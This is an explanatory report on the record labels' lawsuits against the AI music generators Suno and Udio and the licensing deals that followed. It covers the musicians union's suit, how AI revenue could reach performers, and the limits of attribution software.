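# Musicians' challenges to record labels' AI licensing deals with Suno and Udio

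## What are Suno and Udio, and who has a claim on a recorded song?

Suno and Udio are American companies whose software generates complete songs from a typed description. In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group, sued both of them for copying recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and Warner settled with both companies a month later, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). Universal and Warner now license music to the companies they settled with. As of October 2026 Universal was still suing Suno, and Sony was still suing both. The people who wrote and played the music want to know what they will get from the licensing deals. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the union of instrumental musicians in the United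 States and Canada, sued Universal and two Warner labels over the deals. Singers and songwriters have their own complaints, which rest on different legal grounds.

### From a typed description to a song

WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a session at Suno's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mikey Shulman, the chief executive, and a research scientist typed a few words (Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute) and got back a rhythm track, which they refined with editing tools without touching an instrument. Some users leave nearly everything to AI. Christopher Townsend, a rapper in Mississippi, gets lyrics from ChatGPT and has Suno turn them into gospel songs by an invented singer called Solomon Ray. Townsend doesn't sing on any of the songs, which have topped Billboard charts.

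Suno started in 2022 and is much larger than Udio. Shulman said in February 2026 that it had passed two million paying subscribers, and it was valued at $2.45 billion that month. A group including several former Google researchers founded Udio in New York in 2023. Udio has about 25 employees, and fewer users and less capital than Suno. WBUR points out that this gave it a weaker bargaining position with the labels.

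Neither company has published a full account of how its model works. The usual method for building a music generator goes roughly like this:

1. The developer collects recordings and pairs each with text: genre, mood, tempo, instruments, often the lyrics. Collecting them means making copies of the files.
2. A program compresses the audio. Three minutes of CD-quality stereo contain almost 16 million separate measurements, far too many to handle one by one, so the program boils each second down to a short string of numerical codes.
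3. The model receives the text and part of a track's codes, and produces a guess at the missing part. The training software compares the guess with the real codes. It then shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its guesses, very slightly in the direction that would have made this guess better.
4. The software repeats step 3 across the whole collection, an enormous number of times.
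5. After training, a user's prompt takes the place of the text. There is no real track to compare with any more. The model fills in codes from scratch, and a decoder turns them back into sound.

Some generators start from random noise and clean it up in stages instead of filling in codes, but they are trained in much the same way.

The copying happens in step 1, regardless of what the model produces in step 5, so the labels could sue over training without first showing that any particular output infringed. The finished model contains parameters rather than a library of songs, but it can still produce a near-copy of a recording, especially one that appeared many times in the collection.

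Ordinary training also leaves no usable record of which recordings shaped which output. A streaming service can count plays and pay for each one, but if someone asks Suno for an Afrobeat flute tune, nobody can tell from the result whose flute playing contributed to it. Anyone dividing up payments for training therefore needs another rule.

### Who has a stake in one song

Suppose a singer with a major-label contract writes a single called "Ferry at Six" with a professional songwriter, who has a deal with a music publisher. A producer runs the recording and programs the drums. A bassist and four string players come in for one afternoon, on union terms.

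A recorded song has two copyrights, one in the master (the particular recorded performance) and one in the composition (the melody and lyrics). A band that covers "Ferry at Six" uses only the composition. A director who lays the single over a film scene uses both and needs two licences. An AI company that copies the file for training also copies both, and it needs both licences unless it can show fair use, the US copyright defence that permits some copying without a licence.

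| Who | What the claim rests on | Say over a licence of the master |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Ownership or control of the master | Grants it |
| Featured artist (the singer) | Royalty contract with the label | Only what the contract or the label's own policy allows |
| Session musicians (bass, strings) | The union's contract with the label | None; the AFM claims notice and payment |
| Producer | Contract with the artist or label, usually a fee plus a share of royalties | Usually none |
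| Songwriters (including the singer) | The composition | None, but the composition needs its own licence |
| Publisher | Ownership or administration of the composition | None, but it grants the composition licence |

One person can hold more than one claim. The singer here has a royalty claim as performer and a copyright claim as co-writer, and a producer who helped write the tune would have both too. The recording and the composition can be licensed separately, so a label might license the master for AI use while the publisher refuses to license the composition.

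Under US law, a session player can count as an author of a sound recording, and without a contract might own a share of the master. Hiring terms normally prevent this by treating the playing as work made for hire or by transferring any rights the player has, which leaves the label as sole owner. The label can then license the recording without asking the player. The player is still contractually entitled to a union-scale fee, and to further payments if the label uses the recording for certain other purposes.

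Those promises are in the Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA), the AFM's collective contract with record companies, and the lawsuit of June 2026 is based on its "new use" provision. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians union sues UMG and Warner Music*, the union contends that the provision requires the labels to pay its members when recorded work is put to a new commercial use, and that the AI deals are such a use. The claim is for breach of contract, not ownership of the recordings, and the players could win without gaining the power to block future licences.

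A featured artist has usually given up the master too, but with more bargaining power and in exchange for a royalty. Some established artists own their masters and license them to a label, which puts them in the top row of the table. Copyright protects a recording of someone singing but not the sound of the voice itself. A singer who objects to an imitation has to rely on state laws against commercial use of a person's identity, and these laws vary considerably.

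Songwriters start from a stronger legal position because they hold or share in a copyright of their own, but it can be hard to link that copyright to a particular payment. Tiffany Red, a Grammy-winning songwriter, wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while under contract to Universal. She asked Planet Money what percentage of a settlement she would receive if the song turned out to be in the training data.

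Musicians without a label often hold both copyrights in their songs, so they can license them without anyone else's permission, but they have nobody negotiating for them. Tift Merritt, a singer-songwriter who co-chairs the Artists Rights Alliance, told the Associated Press that she worries about labels making AI deals that leave out independent artists. Krystle Delgado, an entertainment lawyer who also records independently, is co-leading a class action against Suno and Udio.

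### The June 2024 complaints

The labels' own lawsuits concerned only masters. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the major labels' trade body, managed both suits and announced them on June 24, 2024. The labels sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts and Udio, whose legal name is Uncharted Labs, in federal court for the Southern District of New York. UMG Recordings' *Complaint* against Suno lists nine plaintiffs, all companies belonging to Universal, Sony or Warner, and includes no performers, songwriters or publishers. Two of the nine, Atlantic Recording Corporation and Warner Records, are now defendants in the union's suit.

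Still, the RIAA presented the litigation as benefiting musicians. In the subtitle of *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024), it promised "Artist, Songwriter, and Rightsholder Control of their Works". The industry also did not object to AI licensing in principle. Mitch Glazier, the RIAA's chief executive, said at the time that it was already working with "responsible developers", and all three majors have since licensed recordings to Klay Vision, a Los Angeles start-up, as *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup* reported.

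The labels' core allegation was that both companies had copied their recordings without permission to train their models. Los Angeles Times' *Major record labels sue AI companies for allegedly stealing copyrighted music* lists well-known tracks from several decades that the labels named, including Jerry Lee Lewis's "Great Balls of Fire", the Beach Boys' "I Get Around", ABBA's "Dancing Queen", Michael Jackson's "Billie Jean" and Green Day's "American Idiot", among others. Each complaint contained two claims, one for recordings made since February 1972 and one for older recordings, as Justia's *Record Companies File Lawsuits Against AI Music Generators* explains. Ordinary federal copyright covers only the newer recordings, while the older ones have a separate federal protection that dates from 2018.

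The labels could not see the training data and accused both companies of being "deliberately evasive" about it, so they cited the generators' outputs as evidence of what it contained. According to Insurance Journal, they said users had recreated elements of "I Got You (I Feel Good)" by James Brown, "All I Want for Christmas Is You" by Mariah Carey and "My Girl" by the Temptations. They also said the generators could produce vocals "indistinguishable" from those of Michael Jackson, Bruce Springsteen and ABBA.

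The labels got such results by writing what they called targeted prompts. Akin Gump's *Copyright Allegations Levied Against Music Generators* (2024) quotes one for Michael Bublé's recording of "Sway". It lists a Canadian smooth male singer, the year 2004, jazz pop, the singer's surname without its accent, the song's title, and the words "latin mambo".

A prompt like that steers the model toward a particular recording, so the output gives little idea of how often an ordinary user, asking for a summer dance track, would get something close to an existing record. It is much better evidence of what the model was trained on, because a generator that had never processed "Sway" would be unlikely to come near that recording however detailed the request. The labels mostly needed evidence of training, because US law allows anyone to imitate the sound of a recording, provided that they do not copy the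 recorded sounds themselves. A convincing imitation of Springsteen therefore does not by itself infringe the copyright in a master recording, but copying his recordings to train the model might.

The labels asked for a declaration that the companies had infringed, an order against further copying, and statutory damages of up to $150,000 per song. They accused Suno of copying 662 songs and Udio of copying 1,670. At the maximum rate, damages would be about $99 million against Suno and $250 million against Udio, the smaller company. The maximum applies only to wilful infringement, so these sums are not forecasts. The lists were also short compared with what a music generator trains on, and longer lists would have raised the totals.

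In a reply the same day, Shulman called Suno's technology "transformative", a term from fair-use law. He said Suno had designed it to generate new music, not to "memorize and regurgitate" old recordings, and did not allow prompts naming specific artists. He also said the company had tried to explain this to the labels before they sued. In a longer statement, Udio compared its model to a student who listens to music and studies scores. It said the aim of training was to grasp musical ideas "that are owned by no one".

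Udio was right that nobody can own a musical idea such as a groove or a chord progression in the abstract. Its comparison with students is weaker, because a student can learn from the radio without copying anything, whereas a developer cannot train a model without making copies, and the labels had sued over those copies. The RIAA called Udio's statement a "startling admission" and said that Suno had "literally been caught on tape" reproducing artists' recordings.

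Suno went further in court filings quoted by Planet Money, acknowledging that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" available on the open internet. That left little dispute over whether Suno had copied the recordings, and the argument moved to whether fair use excused the copying. The admission concerns Suno's older models. Suno has since built one trained mainly on licensed Warner recordings, according to Business Report's *From pirate to partner?*, a summary of a New York Times article.

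The labels also told the courts in 2024 that machine-made music would "directly compete with, cheapen, and ultimately drown out" the work of human artists. The AFM's complaint of June 2026 repeatedly cites the labels' earlier complaints. In a brief that September, the union argued that the labels had sued over harm to human creators and then, once they had licences to sell, maintained that the same creators were entitled to nothing, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). Universal and the Warner labels answer that the SRLA sets no rate for AI, and that musicians who want one should seek it through collective bargaining.

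## What did the labels agree with Suno and Udio?

Universal settled with Udio at the end of October 2025. Warner settled with Udio on November 19 and with Suno on November 25. Each deal ended a lawsuit over past copying and included a licence for future products, so it may involve two kinds of payment: settlement money, which the AI company pays to end old claims, and licence revenue, which it pays for permitted use from then on.

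Up to late October 2026 there was no word of a settlement by Sony, or of one between Universal and Suno, and new plaintiffs were still coming forward. The music publisher Reservoir had just sued Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). The position of the main parties, as last reported, was this:

| | Udio | Suno | Not public |
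|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled and licensed, October 2025 | Still suing | Settlement sum, licence fees, length of the deal |
| Warner | Settled and licensed, November 19, 2025 | Settled and licensed, November 25, 2025 | Payments under both deals, including any for past copying; price of Songkick, a business Warner sold to Suno |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing | (no deal) |
| Merlin (independent labels) | Licensed, January 2026 | No licence reported | Payment rates; any payment for past use |

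### Universal and Udio

In a joint announcement with Udio, Universal Music Group (2025) called the settlement "compensatory". Udio therefore paid or promised something for its past copying, but neither company said how much. The licences cover both recordings and compositions. Udio is to train a new model on "authorized and licensed music" and plans to launch a subscription service built around it in 2026.

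The joint announcement included little about voices. Andrew Sanchez, Udio's chief executive, told users in *A New Era of Music* that they would be able to make new songs in an artist's voice and style, move existing songs into other genres, and blend several songs into a mashup. Artists would set permissions for what users could do.

Udio switched off downloads the same day. Sanchez called this "a significant sacrifice" and gave subscribers extra credits for generating songs. An Associated Press story in Newsday described a backlash and an apparent exodus of paying users. People who made songs to release elsewhere no longer had much reason to pay for Udio.

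Universal agreed, however, that Udio could keep its existing product running during a transition period, inside a "walled garden" where people could play songs but not take them off the service. Udio also promised filtering and fingerprinting, which identifies a recording from its sound. Three weeks later, in a note to users about its Warner deal, Udio confirmed that they still had the same v1 and v1.5 models and could share songs through links that anyone could open. Udio was therefore still selling subscriptions to models it had built before any major label licensed it. Universal and Udio announced no separate terms for this interim use.

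Universal's executives told financial analysts on an earnings call the same week that the deal would ensure artists get paid when their music trains AI, Swift and Whitford (2025) reported in *UMG copyright suit against Udio ends, but AI music dispute continues*. They said it would also let "super fans" engage with artists in more personal ways. Udio said it wanted to offer its users more while supporting artists' rights. It also had reason to end the lawsuit, since it had much less money than Suno to fight it.

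### Udio's other licences

Warner's agreement with Udio resembles Universal's. Warner Music Group (2025) said the agreement resolved the litigation and covered both recorded music and publishing. Users of the future service will be able to make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices of artists and the compositions of songwriters "who choose to participate". Until then, Udio would keep running its closed system. Unlike Universal, Warner did not call the settlement compensatory, and it did not say whether Udio had paid anything for past copying.

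Udio told its users that Universal and Warner had licensed it to train new models on their data and to work with their artists. Users had wondered whether the major labels had bought the company, and Udio said they had not.

Merlin, which negotiates digital licences for independent labels and distributors, signed with Udio on January 20, 2026. It had not been a party to the labels' 2024 lawsuits, so it had no case to settle. Merlin described the deal as a framework for training models on music from members that opt in. Its chief executive, Charlie Lexton, said the talks were based on "consent and fair remuneration". Merlin's members, mostly companies, decide whether to take part, and a label that opts in may or may not have asked its artists. RouteNote, citing Billboard, reported that Udio had not disclosed its payment rates or said whether it would pay for music it had already used.

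Kobalt, a music publisher, granted Udio a licence in April 2026, according to Interspace Music's *Udio Details Functionality of AI Music Application, Starstruck*. Udio needs licences from publishers as well as labels because a licence for a master recording does not cover the composition. Udio has also signed a deal with Believe, a French music company that distributes independent artists and owns the distributor TuneCore.

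### Warner and Suno

Warner's deal with Suno is the more contentious one, because Suno is far bigger and has not agreed to close its service. Warner Music Group (2025) announced it on November 25, 2025, with these main terms:

- The companies settled their litigation. They gave no sum and did not say whether any of the money was for past copying.
- Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and retire the existing ones when it did.
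- Artists and songwriters would decide whether their names, likenesses, voices and compositions appear in new AI-generated songs.
- Only paying users would be able to download songs, up to a monthly cap, with more downloads available at a price.
- Suno bought Songkick, a service that helps people find concerts, from Warner.

The list of things artists control does not include the use of their masters for training. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, later said that Warner "figured out which music to hand over" for training. Warner was also less explicit about compositions than it had been with Udio. It did not say that the Suno licence covers its publishing business, although Robert Kyncl, its chief executive, has told staff that songwriters will share in the revenue.

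Warner's sale of Songkick, a concert-listings service, to Suno makes the deal harder for outsiders to value. SoundGuys reported that the price was undisclosed, so even someone who knew the total Suno paid Warner would not know how much of it was for music. Artists have no obvious claim to the money paid for Songkick, but nothing suggests that the companies used the sale to keep money from artists.

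In *A new chapter in music creation*, Shulman promised Suno's users that they could go on creating original songs as before, and that Suno Studio, the company's professional editing tool, would keep unlimited downloads.

Suno's download caps took effect on September 3, 2026. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) set them at 20 songs a month for the Pro plan and 60 for the Premier plan. Pro costs $8 to $10 a month and Premier $24 to $30, and neither plan had a limit before then, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Free users get seven trial downloads in total, for personal use only. This is slightly looser than the terms Warner had announced, which allowed no downloads of songs made on the free plan.

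Suno says the caps are meant to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. They should slow down someone who floods streaming services from a cheap account, but they do much less to limit the total number of songs exported. If each of Suno's roughly two million paying subscribers used only the Pro allowance, they could still export 40 million songs a month. Premier subscribers working in Studio have no limit.

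### Suno's v6 models

Suno launched the promised models on September 9, 2026, according to *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026). The main model, v6, is for paying subscribers, who can also use v6-wild for less predictable results. A third model, v6-mini, is open to everyone. Users can change one line of a lyric without regenerating the song, or ask for a gospel choir in only the chorus.

Brody said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) that Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on licensed music and user data, with no data from Universal or Sony. Suno credits Warner, BMG and Believe together as partners, but Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) describes the training set as licensed Warner music plus user data, with music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists only then being added. Believe had signed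 the day before the launch, and as recently as April it had been refusing to distribute songs made with Suno.

"User data" could mean several things. Suno generates two versions of each song, and told Music Business Worldwide that it learns from which version people prefer and did not train v6 on audio that users uploaded. Its terms of service would allow more, because they give Suno a perpetual licence to use both what people submit and what the model generates for them, including to improve its models. Universal and Sony dispute Suno's account of v6, and say in a new lawsuit that Suno found a roundabout way to train the models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

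Music Business Worldwide asked Brody how v6 could be better than its predecessors without the recordings of the two largest record companies. He replied that much of what improves a model is "actually not the data it is trained on", and pointed to design and to tuning on users' preferences. He is probably partly right, since developers do improve models in those ways. The claim also serves Suno's interests while Universal and Sony are holding out, because the less Suno needs any particular catalogue, the less it should have to pay for one.

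Brody said Suno was retiring the older models the same day. Songs made with those unlicensed models stay in users' libraries, where people can still play, share, cover and remix them.

### Starstruck and the closed design

Udio's replacement product is called Starstruck, and most public information about it comes from a private webinar that Udio held with Kobalt on April 30, 2026. Hu's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* is based on a recording of the webinar, in which Sanchez demonstrated a phone app for ordinary fans. A user always starts by picking a specific artist and song, then chooses one of four modes.

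If the singer and songwriters of "Ferry at Six" agreed to take part, a fan could use Cover mode to have a different participating artist perform the song with its tune and words unchanged. Reimagine would keep the words and replace the music. Remix could turn the existing recording into a reggae version, for example. In Create mode, the fan would write new lyrics for the singer's voice to perform, within limits on topic and language.

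On Suno, the same fan might ask for a wistful ballad about a ferry, with piano and strings, and get a song not tied to any particular artist. Suno still blocks prompts that ask for a known artist or song, whereas Starstruck requires users to choose an artist.

That affects who can be paid. Udio will know which artist and song a user picked, and royalties are due each time someone presses "create". This lets Udio pay artists even though nobody can tell which training recordings shaped an output. When a Kobalt member asked whether Udio could detect the influence of other songs in the training data, Sanchez answered that this was fundamentally difficult and perhaps impossible. Suno's users don't choose an artist, so Suno shares a portion of its revenue with its partners and leaves them to divide it.

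Starstruck and Suno also differ on ownership. Sanchez said that a recording made on Starstruck would belong to whoever holds the participating artist's rights, which might be a label, a publisher or the artist. The fan pays to make the recording and listen to it. Suno tells paying subscribers that they own what they generate, and they may use downloaded songs commercially. But its terms don't guarantee that any copyright exists in the output, and under them rightsholders may be entitled to collect revenue when a song appears on other platforms.

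Tracks made on Starstruck are meant to stay there. Udio plans to encrypt its streams, put an inaudible watermark in every track, and supply fingerprints so that distributors and streaming services can recognise tracks that have been taken off the platform. Hu points out that the last measure depends on those companies checking. Udio needs their help because someone can always record a song as it plays.

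Starstruck was due in 2026 but had not launched by early September. On the day v6 came out, Kyncl told Warner's staff that the new revenue would grow as Udio and other partners launched their own products, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026).

Suno's artist products were not ready either. Brody calls them "phase two", in which artists who opt in are paid for letting fans build on their music. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie already lets fans remix his songs on Suno, and told Axios that it would be a great benefit to artists "if there is a way to monetize it". In September 2026, both companies were still mainly selling general song generation, though the features built around willing artists had been prominent in every announcement since the first settlement.

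### Why Warner signed with Suno and the other two have not

Kyncl gave Suno's size as the main reason for the deal. He said Suno was growing fast in users and income, and that Warner had "seized this opportunity to shape models". He considered AI "pro-artist" if its models were licensed, payment reflected the value of music on and off the platform, and the use of voices, likenesses and compositions required an opt-in. In his September note, he described Suno as the first chance for Warner's artists and songwriters to earn from people making music as well as listening to it.

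Warner and Suno both had clear commercial reasons to make a deal. By February 2026 Suno was taking in more than $300 million a year in subscriptions, and in June investors valued it at $5.4 billion, up from an earlier $2.45 billion. Warner could sue for years and might lose on fair use, or it could take a share now and get some say over downloads. For Suno, the deal removed one of three powerful plaintiffs and provided training data that it could describe as licensed. Brody, however, says the purpose of the partnerships is to build new products with artists, not to acquire data.

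Universal objects above all to songs leaving the platform where they were made. In early 2026 Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer, argued for "open studios, not walled gardens". A few weeks later Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, said on a Billboard podcast that Suno's lack of interest in a walled garden was a "hat-hanger" in the litigation, as Hu recounts. Universal's objection follows from the argument it and the other majors made in court in 2024, that machine-made songs would drown out human ones. Songs downloaded from Suno can compete with Universal's artists on Spotify, unlike songs that stay inside Udio.

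Suno argues that people want to share what they make, and Udio's experience partly supports this. Hu found that the most popular tracks on Udio got only about 100 plays a month, while those on Suno regularly passed 200,000. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the wall, since Udio was the smaller service to begin with and was already shifting its attention from the website to Starstruck. Still, a gap that wide suggests that walling off the service greatly reduces use, which would also reduce royalties that depend on use. Sanchez answers that most rightsholders and artists will not be comfortable with the technology unless someone tightly controls it.

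Universal has meanwhile kept licensing AI companies. In May 2026 it became the first to sign up for a Spotify tool that will let fans make covers and remixes. On September 10, the day after v6 came out, Universal Music Group (2026) announced a licence for ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, to build a platform for remixes and mashups of tracks "from participating artists". Both products start from a known song, as Starstruck does. Universal seems willing to license AI that reworks its own catalogue but not, so far, a service that produces unlimited unrelated songs that people can take elsewhere.

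Sony's reasons are less clear. It has licensed Klay, as Universal and Warner have, so it can't be against licensing in principle. It is still suing Udio, which has had a walled garden since October 2025, so wanting one doesn't explain much either. Sony may be holding out over money or over what Udio did in the past. Its case against Udio got stronger in April 2026, when Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss its claim that Udio had evaded YouTube's protections against copying, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported. Sony can now reasonably hope for a better price than it would have got in 2025.

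## How would the money reach performers, and what is not disclosed?

Suno and Udio pay the labels, not the performers on the recordings. If Sony gets a better price than it could have had in 2025, its artists will gain only to the extent that they receive a share under their contracts or Sony's own policy. Licence revenue fits fairly well into the way labels already pay royalties, but settlement money fits badly, and artists have a weaker claim to it.

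### From the AI company to the artist

Licence revenue starts with subscription fees. In March 2026 Kyncl told an investor conference that Suno's two million subscribers were paying an average of $12.50 a month. Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl talks Suno, AI, the value of music and more* reports that he described Warner's AI deals as "all on a variable basis", unlike the flat fees that news publishers accept. Warner's income therefore rises and falls with Suno's business. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026), Brody said Suno began sharing revenue on the day it launched v6; each rightsholder divides its own share.

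Once the money is at the label, it normally has to get through four steps before a featured artist sees any of it:

1. The label decides which recordings earned the money. For streaming, play counts settle this. A payment from Suno covers a whole catalogue, so the label has to choose a rule.
2. The label multiplies the amount assigned to an artist's recordings by the royalty rate in that artist's contract.
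3. The label checks whether the artist still owes it anything. If the advances and recoverable costs exceed the royalties earned so far, the label keeps the new royalties and reduces the debt. This is recoupment.
4. The artist gets whatever remains, and may have to pay a producer and a manager out of it.

Older contracts have no rate for AI licences, so a performer's share can depend heavily on which existing clause applies. Many contracts pay a modest royalty on records sold and a much larger share, often half, when the label licenses a master to another company. Eminem's early producers had a contract like that with a Universal label. In 2010 a federal appeals court agreed with them that iTunes downloads counted as licensing, which paid 50%, rather than sales, which paid 12% to 20%. An artist whose contract has similar wording could make the same argument about Suno.

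Recoupment can take income even from songs that earned back their costs long ago. Ingham quotes Matt Ellis, Universal's chief financial officer, in *On… Universal, Spotify, Virgin, and the ‘leakage’ causing analyst discomfort* as saying that the label recoups an advance from an artist's older catalogue as well as from future releases. If the singer of "Ferry at Six" took a large advance for her next album, AI income from the old single could go toward repaying it.

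For a session musician, the calculation stops at step 2 because there is no royalty rate to multiply. Any AI money for the bassist on "Ferry at Six" has to come from a rule outside the singer's contract. For internet and satellite radio, US law reserves 5% of the royalties under a compulsory licence for session players and backing singers, but this rule doesn't apply to a licence that a label negotiates with an AI company. The AFM says its own agreement with the labels covers this case. According to Music Business Worldwide, the union's complaint accuses Universal and Warner of failing to share both the settlement proceeds and the future revenue.

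Settlement money is hard to allocate at step 1 because it pays for copying done years ago and has no subscribers or usage figures attached. A label could divide it among the recordings listed in its lawsuit or spread it over the whole catalogue. It could also keep the money, after legal costs, as its own damages, on the ground that it owned the copyrights and brought the case. Some contracts give artists part of what a label recovers in court, but a clause written for a lawsuit over one pirated album may be hard to apply to a lump sum covering a catalogue. Tiffany Red's question about her percentage assumed a line item for "Replay", which may not exist because Udio and Universal could have settled without itemizing the payment.

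### What Universal and Warner have promised

Universal's announcement of the Udio deal distinguished the settlement from licensing revenue. It said that "in addition to the compensatory legal settlement", the licences would provide "further revenue opportunities" for artists and songwriters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Insurance Journal (2025) paraphrased this as meaning that the settlement would compensate Universal's artists. Universal may have meant that, since "further" suggests artists were already getting something from the settlement. But "compensatory" could equally mean that Udio had compensated Universal, and the sentence contains no promise to pass any of the settlement on to artists.

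Universal has been clearer about licences. Its executives told analysts in October 2025 that artists would get paid when their music trains AI. After the union sued, a spokesperson said Universal was striking AI licensing agreements "to ensure they are compensated", but the company hasn't published a rate.

Warner's promises also concern licensing revenue. Before the Suno settlement, Kyncl wrote that artists and songwriters would "share in every dollar that's earned" under licensing deals, Music Business Worldwide reported. In a September 2026 note to staff, which Axios obtained, he wrote that Warner's artists and songwriters "will share in revenue generated by Suno's more than 2 million paying ...".

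This is the closest either label has publicly come to a commitment that an artist could check, because it identifies the service and the source of the money. But Kyncl gave no percentage or payment date, and he didn't say whether every Warner artist will share or only those whose recordings Warner handed over for training. He was writing about subscription revenue, so the note doesn't cover any settlement money. An artist with an unrecouped balance could also "share in" the revenue by having it credited against that balance, and receive nothing.

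In August 2026 Kyncl told investors that AI licences would "contribute materially" to growth in Warner's subscription streaming revenue in the financial year starting that October, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue* (2026). Warner took in about $1.86 billion in the quarter to June, or roughly $7.4 billion a year. One percent of that is $74 million, about a quarter of Suno's annualised subscription revenue in February. For Suno alone to raise Warner's total revenue by even 1%, it would have to hand over a large part of its income or grow a great deal. Warner's deals with Udio, Klay and Stability AI will also add some revenue.

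Warner and its artists also share the risk that Suno's subscribers leave. Complete Music Update, in a sceptical analysis of Kyncl's strategy, noted that Suno's own pitch deck showed only 25% of subscribers remaining after 30 days. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how well the deal is doing, because Warner plans to include AI licence income in its subscription streaming revenue.

### What artists' representatives asked

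The Music Artists Coalition, a non-profit that speaks for US music creators, questioned Universal on October 30, 2025, the day after the Udio announcement. Irving Azoff, the artist manager who founded it, said that in earlier deals everyone had talked about partnership while artists ended up "on the sidelines with scraps". The coalition asked what percentage of revenue would go to artists rather than to labels and AI companies, both when music trains a model and when the model generates something new. It also asked whether settlement payments would go to artists or toward their unrecouped balances, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. Complete Music Update's *Artists must have creative control in AI deals* (2025) reports that the coalition's first question was whether Udio had paid any settlement money at all.

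The coalition was "cautiously optimistic but insistent on details" about the deal, said Jordan Bromley, a lawyer on its board. Music Creators North America, an alliance of creators' groups, later also demanded that record companies, publishers and AI companies disclose such terms, according to CIAM's *MCNA Demands Transparency in UMG-Udio Deal, AI Settlements and Licensing Agreements*.

Most of the details were still missing when v6 came out almost a year later. Warner and BMG had both said that artists and songwriters would be paid, but neither had disclosed how much each would get or how it would divide the money, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*. An artist trying to estimate a payment would need to know at least the following:

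- How much Suno and Udio paid to end the old claims, if Suno paid anything.
- What portion of its revenue each company shares. Brody confirmed to Axios that Suno shares revenue, but declined to give the terms.
- What percentage the label then passes to artists, and whether it recoups first.
- Whether a label also received shares in Suno or Udio. Universal and Warner mentioned none when they announced the deals, which doesn't rule them out.
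- How the label decides which recordings earned the money.
- Whether artists can audit any of this. Many record contracts let an artist inspect the label's royalty accounts, but that may not include seeing the licence itself or Suno's usage data.

The companies have an ordinary commercial reason to keep the price between them secret. Warner wouldn't want its next licensee to know the lowest rate it has accepted, and Suno wouldn't want Universal to know the highest it has paid. That reason is much less persuasive for withholding the rule by which a label divides the money among its own artists, since the label could publish the rule without revealing any dollar figures.

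### Three ways to divide the money

The simplest rule is for the label to divide the AI money according to each artist's share of its streams over some period. An artist with 1% of the label's streams gets 1% of the pool. The data already exist, and nobody has to inspect the model. But an artist's share of streams may have little to do with how useful their recordings are for training. A rarely streamed collection of flute recordings could be very useful, yet its players would get almost nothing.

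A label can instead pay for use of a named artist or song, as Starstruck's design allows. This links payment to use about as clearly as streaming does. But it pays nothing for the training recordings that taught the model how drums and voices sound in general, and nothing to artists whom nobody picks.

Technical attribution is meant to work where users name nobody. Software estimates which training recordings influenced an output and divides the payment accordingly.

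Kyncl expects AI to shift the basis for royalties from market share toward attribution. He told the March conference that people making music with AI will mostly start from "familiar iconic content", so most of the value will go to its owners, which he described as "rewarding quality". He compared it to putting a song on an Instagram video, where people type in a title or an artist they already know. There, the person chooses the song, so no software has to work out where the sound came from. The comparison fits Starstruck and the remix tools that Spotify is planning, but not Suno's main product, which blocks prompts naming an artist.

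The prediction also suits a company that owns many famous old recordings, though familiar recordings aren't necessarily better. A new Warner artist could earn less under such a rule than under one based on market share. Warner still has to divide the money now coming in from Suno by market share, technical attribution or some rule of its own, and it hasn't said which.

### What attribution software can measure

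Some of what people call attribution is record-keeping. A developer with good records can state exactly which recordings it used for training. That would be enough to pay a flat fee per recording and to answer the union's question about whose work the labels licensed. It wouldn't show which recordings influenced a particular generated song.

Software can also measure how much an output resembles an existing recording, by comparing melody, rhythm or the sound of the instruments. This works best on near-copies. It is a poor guide to the origins of ordinary outputs, because thousands of funk records have similar bass lines, and the closest match may be one the model never processed.

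Paying for influence is harder because it requires knowing how the output would have differed if the developer had left "Ferry at Six" out of the training set. In principle, the developer could remove the song, train the model again and compare the results. But Suno trained its older models on tens of millions of songs, according to MusicRadar, so retraining for each one is impractical. Researchers instead estimate a recording's influence, either by calculating how strongly it pushed the model's parameters toward producing the output, or by making a finished model partly "forget" the recording and seeing how the output changes. Properly checking these estimates would require the retraining that the methods are meant to avoid.

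Better software won't remove every difficulty. Suppose 500 recordings in the training set have nearly the same groove. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score close to zero, although the model couldn't have learned the groove if all 500 were missing. Someone then has to decide whether the 500 should split a payment and how big it should be. Software can't settle that because it depends on what the contributors deserve. Sanchez was probably thinking of problems like these when he told Kobalt's members that detecting the influence of other songs might be impossible.

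Warner is more hopeful about attribution, and on June 10, 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Sureel AI, a start-up that sells attribution software. Warner Music Group (2026) said that Sureel breaks every work into parts to create its "AI DNA", and traces how AI models use those parts. Sureel also tracks the use of artists' voices and likenesses, and its registry holds millions of music files. STIM, the Swedish collecting society, had named Sureel its preferred attribution provider for a collective AI licence in September 2025, according to Youbeat's *The Labels Struck the AI Deals* (2026).

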